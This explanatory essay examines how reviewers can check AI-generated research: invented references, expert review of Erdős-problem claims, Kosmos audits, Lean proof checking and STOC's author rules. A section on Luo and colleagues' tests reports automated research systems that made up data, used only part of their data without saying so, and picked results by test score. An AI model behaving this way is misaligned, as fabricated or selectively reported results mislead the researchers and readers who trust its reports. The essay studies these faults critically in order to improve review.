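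### What the finished paper hides

Reviewers used to be able to spot careless work fairly often from how it was presented, because a muddled argument or a badly labelled graph suggested that the experiment might be muddled too. This test was quick, though unfair to authors writing in a second language. But a language model can write a smooth account of a bad experiment. The FARS reviewers gave the papers' presentation an average of 2.46 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. Their overall ratings tracked contribution much more closely than presentation, so the good writing did not completely mislead them. However, they had access to the logs and code, which most referees don't have.

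Reviewers could also once assume that the author had checked the work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave each group of AI agents a topic and told it to make correct, useful progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and proofs that the two researchers think would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and released the whole collection, including the unchecked part, so that others could examine it. They argue that peer review is meant to be a second check, and that nobody has done the first one here.

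Some authors clearly don't check their papers before submitting them. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with unfilled blanks or notes admitting that some results are not real. One describes its values as "simulated placeholder results" to be replaced with actual ones. Shah points out that this doesn't establish that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. Such cases are also easy for a reviewer to catch. If the author had deleted the note and left the numbers, the paper alone might have shown no sign of a problem.

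In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two automated systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for hidden faults of this sort. They invented a puzzle that the systems could not have met in training, in which a program has to learn a secret rule about rows of coloured shapes. In one experiment they deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored only about 80 or 70 per cent. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported scores between 97 and 100 per cent. It had often used only part of the data it was given, or had made up new data, and its papers did not always mention this.

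Another experiment tested for selective reporting. In machine learning, test data should not be used to choose a method, because anyone who tries many methods and keeps the one with the best test score will get a high score partly by luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments to choose from. They then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst results in development had the best test score. The AI Scientist never picked that candidate before the swap, but picked it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent. A reader of the resulting paper would see one good score and nothing about the other four candidates.

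### How much the artefact trace helps

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the logs and code help in detecting four such faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, training on the test data, misusing performance measures and selecting results by their test scores. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the faulty ones. The model was right 51.4 per cent of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0 per cent of the time with the logs and code as well. The share of faulty projects it caught rose from 47.0 to 78.3 per cent, and the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged fell from 44.3 to 30.0 per cent.

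This is good evidence that the information is in the trace and mostly missing from the paper. It is weaker evidence about human referees, because the detector was a 2025 language model with instructions on which fault to look for, and the researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand. A specialist might do better than the model with the paper alone, by noticing that a result is too good to be true, but might do worse with several thousand lines of logs.

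False alarms would also create extra work. Suppose 100 papers out of 1,000 have one of these faults. At the rates Luo and colleagues measured, the detector would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound papers, so somebody would have to check 348 traces to find the 78. That is still far better than using the paper alone, where a flag would mean almost nothing. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for AI-produced papers, and on this evidence they are right. But a trace doesn't prove honesty, because a dishonest author could edit the logs to hide a fault, much as Luo and colleagues edited some to plant faults.

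### Invented references that passed review

An invented reference looks like a real one, but anyone can check it by searching for the title. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked the references in the 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at three leading language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They used software to compare the references with databases of real papers, then checked the suspicious ones by hand. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Of these papers, 154 were from EMNLP 2025, the last of the conferences, where they made up 3.7 per cent of all papers. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only references that seemed to point to certain collections.

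*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports a scan of 4,841 accepted papers that found 100 invented references in 51 of them, about 1 per cent. At least three reviewers had read each paper. Some of the references should have been hard to miss, such as one whose author is "Firstname Lastname". GPTZero sells the scanning software, and a few of its examples are milder than the title suggests. One is a real paper with two authors missing and a wrong one added, which the FARS audit would have treated as a slip in the bibliography. The 1 per cent figure is well below the one in twenty that Naito cites for NeurIPS and USENIX Security together. Different definitions of an invented reference may explain part of the gap.

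Other fields have the same problem. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counts three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led a search of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, told Lin for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026) that the rate had risen from about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Topaz began the work after a chatbot added an invented reference to one of his own commentaries. He missed it when he checked the references, but the journal's editor caught it.

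These counts cover only the invented references that got through, so they would leave out that editor's success and can't give a catch rate. But Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, finds that journals and preprint moderators stop only a fraction of invented references. An invented reference also doesn't prove that an AI system wrote the paper, since authors copy faulty entries from search engines and from each other.

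It's hard to blame reviewers much for missing invented references. The median paper in the study by Sakai and colleagues had 39 references, and at two minutes each, looking them all up would take 78 minutes. Software can do most of this checking before a reviewer sees the paper. The problem may already be shrinking. Invented references "may be a thing of the past", according to the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) from late November. But software that removes them also removes a useful warning that nobody had read the sources. Someone who knows the literature would still need to check whether a real paper supports the claim that cites it.

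### What a favourable review can certify

Suppose half of the papers sent to a journal contain one serious error, and each of three reviewers has a 30 per cent chance of catching it, roughly as in the *BMJ* test. If the reviewers work independently, all three will miss the error about a third of the time. A paper that all three pass then still has about a one-in-four chance of containing a serious error, down from one in two. If the three all miss the same errors, they are no better than one reviewer, and the chance is about 41 per cent.

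A specific objection can be worth much more than general approval. If one reviewer shows that the code trains on the test data, it doesn't matter that two others liked the paper. Reviewers can also confirm, for example, that the numbers in the main table match the logs, or that the program does what the methods section describes. If they have only the finished paper, they can judge whether the argument is coherent and whether the result would matter if it were true, but they can't confirm that the system ran the experiment only once or used all the data.

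## What do domain experts add to a review?

Domain experts can catch faults that don't show up in the paper, the code or the logs. Even when the program runs and the numbers match, someone may have published the same result decades ago, or the data may be unable to support the conclusion. To notice these problems, a reviewer needs to know what others in the field have already done, which unwritten conventions specialists follow, how large an effect is believable, and what a measurement really captures.

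### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered through papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website, where he lists each one as open or solved.

In autumn 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the open problems, and it pointed him to a published solution, according to Scientific American. He and Mark Sellke, who had taken leave from a university post to work at OpenAI, then looked for more. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they report finding published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open, and partial progress in the literature on ten others.

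Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems." His post is no longer online, but eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes it. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*.

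Bloom could correct the claim without finding a mathematical mistake, because he had compiled the list of problems and knew that one marked "open" might already have been solved. A referee could have checked all ten solutions line by line and passed every one without noticing that other mathematicians had worked them out years earlier.

Some of the criticism of OpenAI was also inaccurate. Sawhney had used the model to search the literature, and it gave him a reference, but Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. Bloom hadn't known about any of the ten solutions, so even an expert reviewer will sometimes be wrong if she judges novelty from memory alone.

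Similar mistakes followed. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-written proof of problem 333 and announced that the problem was the first of Erdős's that a language model had solved on its own. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that another user replied within hours that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that problem 397, which AI systems also solved, had already appeared in a 2012 contest to select China's mathematical olympiad team.

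Barreto and his friend Liam Price did better in January with problem 728, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that KoishiChan, a forum member who had often found earlier solutions to supposedly new AI results, searched for one to this problem and found none. The forum trusted the search because of KoishiChan's record, which mattered more in this case than academic rank.

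### What AI has since solved on the list

AI systems have solved many open Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* summarises a community register with data to 30 June 2026. It lists 57 problems with an AI result, little human involvement and no comparable earlier work, and another 24 for which someone later found comparable earlier work. By those labels, about three in ten of the results that initially looked new had a precedent. This proportion is rough because the categories overlap and the register includes partial and incorrect results.

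*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reported in May 2026 that a Google DeepMind system had resolved 9 of 353 open problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. That month OpenAI announced a disproof of Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time the company published comments from nine outside mathematicians with the proof. Bloom was one of them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Another, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. In August OpenAI's Astra model solved three more Erdős problems.

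Bloom's website listed 1,217 Erdős problems, 652 of them open. For a test by the research group Epoch AI, he picked the 68 open problems that he considered both significant and difficult. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of them with a budget of $300 per problem, and three more in further attempts with larger budgets. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved about three to five problems of this quality. Without a specialist's selection, a report that AI has solved an Erdős problem could refer to a problem at the level of a contest question or to one whose solution merits publication in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

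A problem's fame also does not determine how important a solution is. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known statement about polynomial maps, in three or more dimensions. Liu notes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

### Conventions, plausible effects and measurements

Domain experts can also recognize when a correct answer addresses the wrong question. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran its research agent, Aletheia, on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians could mark 200 of its answers as definitely right or wrong. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős meant. The other 50 solved a different problem,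 often a trivial one.

Most of these misreadings involved terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom had explained his conventions on the website, but the team had not given them to Aletheia. In other cases the wording was wrong. The website had accurately copied problem 75 from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated the question there. The team discovered this only after consulting outside experts.

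Feng and colleagues spent longer on these questions, and on looking for earlier solutions, than on checking whether the proofs were correct. A review that checked only the proofs would have missed this work, which was the most difficult part. During the review, their count of new solutions that Aletheia had found by itself fell from nine to five.

In experimental fields, specialists also know roughly which effects are plausible. This matters when an AI system can test thousands of relationships overnight. Suppose it tests 1,000, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting each real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm for each of the others. If 100 effects are real, it will report 80 true effects and 45 false ones. If only ten are real, it will report eight true effects and about 50 false ones. Every reported effect has passed the same statistical test, so the reader can't use the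 p-values to tell which situation applies. A specialist with twenty years in the area will at least have some idea how often such effects turn out to be real.

An expert's sense of what is plausible can be wrong. Mathematicians generally believed the unit-distance conjecture until OpenAI's model disproved it. An implausible result should be checked more carefully, but a reviewer who rejects results for being implausible will sometimes reject a discovery.

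Experts also know what a measurement can show. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, analyses data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours before it writes its reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) gave the system measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice. It correctly reproduced an unpublished finding that the brain cells seemed to be recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then ruled out that the cells were also making nucleotides from scratch. The data couldn't settle that, because they showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it.

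### An expert audit of Kosmos

Mitchener and colleagues also asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The experts tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos cited for it. The table gives their verdicts, with counts that fit the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Share accurate | Implied count |
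|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos was much less reliable when it interpreted results than when it calculated them. Mitchener and colleagues think this is probably because it treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The sample included only 19 interpretive statements, so their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent, and the company chose the three reports they came from as representative. Still, an editor who has a specialist for one afternoon should ask her to read the interpretation and get someone else to rerun the code.

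A smaller audit from November 2026 found a similar pattern in newer systems. In *ScientistCrew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had two people check five AI-written papers, two from their own system of 30 specialised agents and three from a single Claude Code agent. The numbers were almost always right, but some claims were broader than the study supported. For example, an experiment that tests only logistic regression can't support a conclusion about linear classifiers in general.

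ScientistCrew's automatic checker had passed some overreaching sentences because the data supported a narrower claim. Nguyen and Bagci then made the system list what each study had not tested, and the checker caught four of the five overreaching sentences, up from three. Five sentences are too few to show how well the fix works. The list also has to cover the ways readers will generalise from a result, which are easier to predict for someone who knows the field.

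### Subject knowledge, statistics and the habits of AI systems

A single expert rarely knows everything a review needs. In another test, Kosmos proposed that a genetic variant protects against type 2 diabetes partly by increasing the binding of the regulatory protein ATF3 to DNA. It had searched several databases for signs that any of 12 regulatory proteins controlled the nearby genes, and only ATF3 gave a significant result (p = 0.042).

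A geneticist could judge whether ATF3 is a reasonable candidate in the pancreas. A statistician would ask what other searches Kosmos ran. If it tested 12 proteins once each, independently, and none had a real effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. The team later found outside evidence for the role of SSR1, one of the genes, but that evidence doesn't test the link with ATF3.

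*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo et al., 2007) reports an experiment on what a statistician adds to a review. The researchers randomly assigned 129 manuscripts at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal, to four groups. One group had only the usual clinical reviewers, one also had a statistical reviewer, one had clinical reviewers whom the editors had encouraged to use a reporting checklist, and one had both the statistical reviewer and the checklist. Two assessors who didn't know which group each manuscript was in scored it before and after review.

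In the main analysis of 115 manuscripts, adding a statistician improved the score by 5.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). That is more than a third of the 15-point gap between the first versions of the journal's accepted and rejected papers. Suggesting a checklist added only 0.9 points, which could have been chance.

This is good evidence for adding a statistician to a panel of subject specialists, and it suggests that a checklist is a poor substitute. But the statistician was an extra reviewer, so some of the benefit may have come from having one more reader. The scores measured how well the papers reported their research, not whether the findings were true. All of the papers were also written by people rather than AI.

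A clinician or statistician may not know how AI systems tend to go wrong. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), researchers hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by AI agents. According to Nguyen and Bagci's summary, most of the unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A referee who expects invented numbers might accept a figure after finding it in the logs, while one who knows about this kind of error would also check which run it came from.

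Language models may not be good at this check either. In the same study, one model accepted about three times as many misplaced numbers as a rule-based checker, although it also confirmed more of the correct ones. Knowledge of models' habits is likely to go out of date faster than knowledge of statistics, because each new model may have different habits.

### Where expert judgement goes wrong

Experts have loyalties and blind spots, and these are often strongest close to their own work. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied nearly 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She counted a committee member as close to an applicant if the member had recently cited the applicant's work. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones, so she compared applicants who had the same number of close members but differed in how many of those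 were permanent.

For research of the same quality, each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 2 per cent, for example from 20 to 20.4 per cent. But close reviewers were better at telling strong applications from weak ones. Li estimates that removing their influence would have reduced the quality of NIH-funded research by 2 to 3 per cent.

Li's results suggest that an editor should usually keep a well-informed reviewer who has some connection to the work, and ask the reviewer to declare it. However, Li measured quality by later publications and citations, which partly reflect what people in the field already like. An AI system has no personal ties to reviewers, but a reviewer may still favour its paper because it makes the reviewer's own subject look important.

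Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that evaluators gave lower scores to research proposals close to their own expertise. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, they randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 evaluators at a research university. Each evaluator scored 15 proposals without knowing who had written them, which gave 2,130 scores. Evaluators also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which the researchers identified by keyword combinations that had not appeared in earlier papers.

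The two studies can both be right, because NIH reviewers knew whose work they were judging and could favour it, whereas Boudreau's evaluators saw no names. Specialists also probably notice more problems in work they understand well. Boudreau's experiment compared scores and didn't follow the projects, so it can't show that the harsher specialists were wrong.

Editors can't directly compare scores from different kinds of reviewers. If two specialists give one AI-produced paper a 5 and two outsiders give another a 6, the second paper may well be worse. Giving each paper the same mix of reviewers would be fairer. A surprising result should also go to someone from a neighbouring field, who may be less attached to the accepted view.

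Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from 49 language technology researchers with AI-generated ideas on the same topics. Seventy-nine researchers, who did not know which ideas were which, rated the AI ideas as more novel on average, at 5.64 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. Reviewers agreed with each other only 56 per cent of the time, on a measure where chance would give 50.

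The following year, in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers spent more than 100 hours on each project and wrote it up as a short paper. When other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing the source, the ratings of the AI ideas had fallen significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the AI system's lead had disappeared.

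The projects were few and all in one field, and the AI models date from 2024. Even so, a funder who chooses between AI-generated proposals from short descriptions will probably overrate some of them. A small pilot study would give the experts something better to judge.

### The shortage of experts

Expert review is limited by the number of reviewers available. A Kosmos report contains three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each. If a specialist needed half an hour per claim, checking one report would take about a working week, although Kosmos may have finished the research in half a day. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system has written and checked, and that no human is going to read them.

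Feng and colleagues used specialists sparingly. An AI checker first cut Aletheia's 700 answers to 212. Mathematicians who mostly weren't specialists in the relevant areas then reduced these to 27, which the specialists examined. The team accepted that this middle step might be less accurate, so it may have discarded some good answers. Losing a good answer matters little when it concerns an obscure conjecture, but would matter much more if it were a warning about a drug.

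Experts may also lose interest. Price says he can't verify the proofs he gets from language models, so he relies on Barreto to help him find mathematicians who can. This led to a joint paper on problem 1196 with the mathematician Terence Tao and others. But Tao has since stepped away from the forum to concentrate on other work. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them because he sees no point now that AI can.

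People usually become experts by practicing on problems that matter little to anyone else. Feng and colleagues judged some of Aletheia's new solutions to be at the level of exercises for graduate students. If students give such exercises to an AI system, they may never learn enough to referee its harder proofs, though it is too early to know how much they will lose.

*What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 articles on the skills researchers need when they use language models. Subject expertise and the ability to check AI output came up most often, with 123 of 346 mentions, compared with 38 for writing good prompts. These figures count some mentions twice, and they reflect what researchers recommend rather than evidence that the recommended training works. Still, it would be odd to teach students to prompt a model before they can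 tell when its answer is wrong.

Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active members of Bloom's forum, almost completed a master's degree in mathematics and now works for a customer-service company. He keeps learning by working through each idea a language model gives him until he understands it, then trying to simplify and generalise it. He says his final proofs are easier to read than the model's. Graduate programmes could give students credit for doing the same with AI-produced proofs, which would train new specialists and get some of the unread papers checked.

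## If a computer has checked a proof, what is left for people to review?

Mathematicians can now get a proof checked without asking a specialist to read it. The most widely used program for this is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean accepts or rejects the proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes formal checking as a way around a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no mathematician can verify every result she builds on, so she relies on people and journals she knows.

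In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules, whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote it. A reader who relies on this check doesn't have to trust the author, but she still has to trust the statement of the theorem, the axioms (assumptions the proof may use without proving) and the kernel.

The axioms are easy to check, because a single command lists the ones a proof uses. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* allows three standard axioms. Anything else on the list suggests that the author has assumed something extra or skipped a step.

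The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a mistake in the kernel's code. It also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug that the newer version no longer had. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

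*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so a false proof would have to get past several proof checkers at once. One of these kernels, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and that proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Even so, *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends the strictest checks for them.

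### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel cannot check whether a theorem says what its author meant. On his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a simple example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The formal statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

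That mistake does little harm, since nobody will manage to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an author wants to state that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. She could write that for every number N there is a number p such that p is larger than N and both p and p + 2 are prime. If she instead writes that *if* p is larger than N, then both are prime, the theorem becomes trivial. The choice p = 0 always works, because 0 is never larger than N, so the condition never applies and the sentence counts as true. The kernel would correctly accept a very short proof of this statement, even in a file named after the twin prime conjecture.

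Tao warned in February 2026 that this sort of error is a particular risk when an AI system writes the formal statement as well as the proof. The code may also not state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard estimates that this is true of about 38 of the 290 with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases covers the main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper might easily assume that it does.

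A Lean proof may differ from the written proof even when both state the same theorem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. In such cases, the theorem can be right even if the paper's argument for it is wrong.

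Checking a statement can be a large job. To understand what Axiom Math's system proved about the classification of finite simple groups, a reader needs to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. This is decent evidence, because a wrong definition would often leave a group off the list and make the theorem false. But a definition that covers too much would make the theorem easier to prove, and only a careful reader would notice.

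### How the Riemann hypothesis passed

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of this function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. If true, it tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with almost no comments and no accompanying paper. Alpöge wrote in a four-page note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). A draft in ordinary prose had run past 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it.

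Eight days earlier, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Volunteers answered all four within about a day.

| Buzzard's question | Who answered it, and how |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
| Does the code compile? | Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file on the day of release, and dozens of other people reported the same result |
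| Does it prove that statement? | Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Lean's own kernel and several independently written ones accepted the proof |

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The slowest runs were still going the next morning. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo later tested a much shorter version of the proof, with the same theorems, on six kernels. All six had accepted it by 26 November (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

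The question about the statement was unusually easy to answer here. Mathlib's definition takes only a line or two, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in a journal more than a year before anyone had a proof, so Alpöge and Claude had no chance to shape the statement they had to prove. Most AI-produced theorems are new, so their authors have to write the formal statement themselves, and somebody else has to read it.

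Claude also had a part in the checking. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their tests with Claude Code, and Claude had written con-leche. But the verdict doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, because nanoda, which was written by a human programmer, Chris Bailey, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes the logs, the exported proof and the commands, so a sceptic with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

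### Explaining and using the proof

The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, but when Maier wrote on 23 November, nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November from most to least "digested". A proof about the Euler equations that people can read ranks first. A paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, whose strategy is clear but which still needs proper writing up, ranks second. Alpöge's proof, which exists only in Lean, ranks last.

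Mathematicians immediately began trying to understand the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function. The unfinished guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the code.

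Other volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use, but could remove only about 8 per cent. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines, along with a longer edition meant for reading. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, estimates that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. That is still very long, but a group of specialists could read it, which nobody could do with 250,000 pages.

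People can use the theorem before they understand the proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they no longer need the assumption. Volunteers have already combined Alpöge's code with an earlier formal proof to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers. If a paper assumes the *generalized* Riemann hypothesis, someone who knows the field has to check which version it needs. Alpöge proved it for one family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but mathematicians often use the name for much wider families.

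New methods are harder to extract from a checked proof than consequences are. Tao (2026) wrote in September that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly change weather forecasting. He thought the problem could instead set the stage for further progress in the field, and feared that a mainly AI-generated solution would spoil it for that purpose. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposes using AI to improve people's understanding of mathematics instead of replacing it. The shorter rewrite of Alpöge's proof is mildly encouraging because it appeared within five days, with AI help, but a shorter proof doesn't necessarily teach anyone a new method.

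A proof check in Lean doesn't show whether a theorem is interesting. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, a former journal editor, told the Simons Foundation that journals ask whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean checks only correctness, and it will certify a result as trivial as 17 plus 18 is 35. Nobody needed a referee to say that the Riemann hypothesis was important, but for hundreds of less famous theorems, judging whether they are interesting may be most of the work left to reviewers.

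### Who answers for a proof that nobody understands?

The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the announcement of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on the day it came out. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argues that no person can claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The association also objects to AI companies' growing power over research, and thinks their way of producing proofs excuses people from responsibility for scientific work.

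The complaint about certainty is weak, because no referee offers full certainty either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres summarises, calls a Lean certificate the strongest check available. An event of the same day supports him. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

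The association makes a stronger case about understanding and responsibility. Alpöge put his name to the proof, as a journal would require, and Tao notes that mathematicians at least have a human author to consult. But if a number theorist asks why a particular step works, or whether it would work for other L-functions, Alpöge may not know. His not knowing does less harm in mathematics than it would in medicine, because anyone who doubts the theorem can rerun the checks without his help.

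### STOC asks authors to explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading venue for the mathematics of computation, has decided to test whether authors understand their papers. Its organisers argue in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone cares about them. They say such authors would give poor talks and couldn't answer basic questions.

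For the 2027 conference, each person may therefore appear on at most five submissions. Authors must give their names, and the organisers post every submission publicly, partly to discourage unfinished drafts. Since the papers are public, reviewers can show them to language models without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but must disclose how. The STOC call for papers requires all listed authors to be human and take full responsibility for the contents.

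STOC also requires a 20-to-30-minute video for every paper, in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the result, the main ideas and the difficulties. Under its *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The committee may also reject a paper that is too hard to follow. Alpöge's proof, as it was released, would probably have failed these rules regardless of how many kernels accepted it.

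Even with the rules, STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, though there might have been more without the limit. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last nearly 700 hours. If three people watched each video and the 99 committee members shared the work equally, each member would spend about 21 hours watching.

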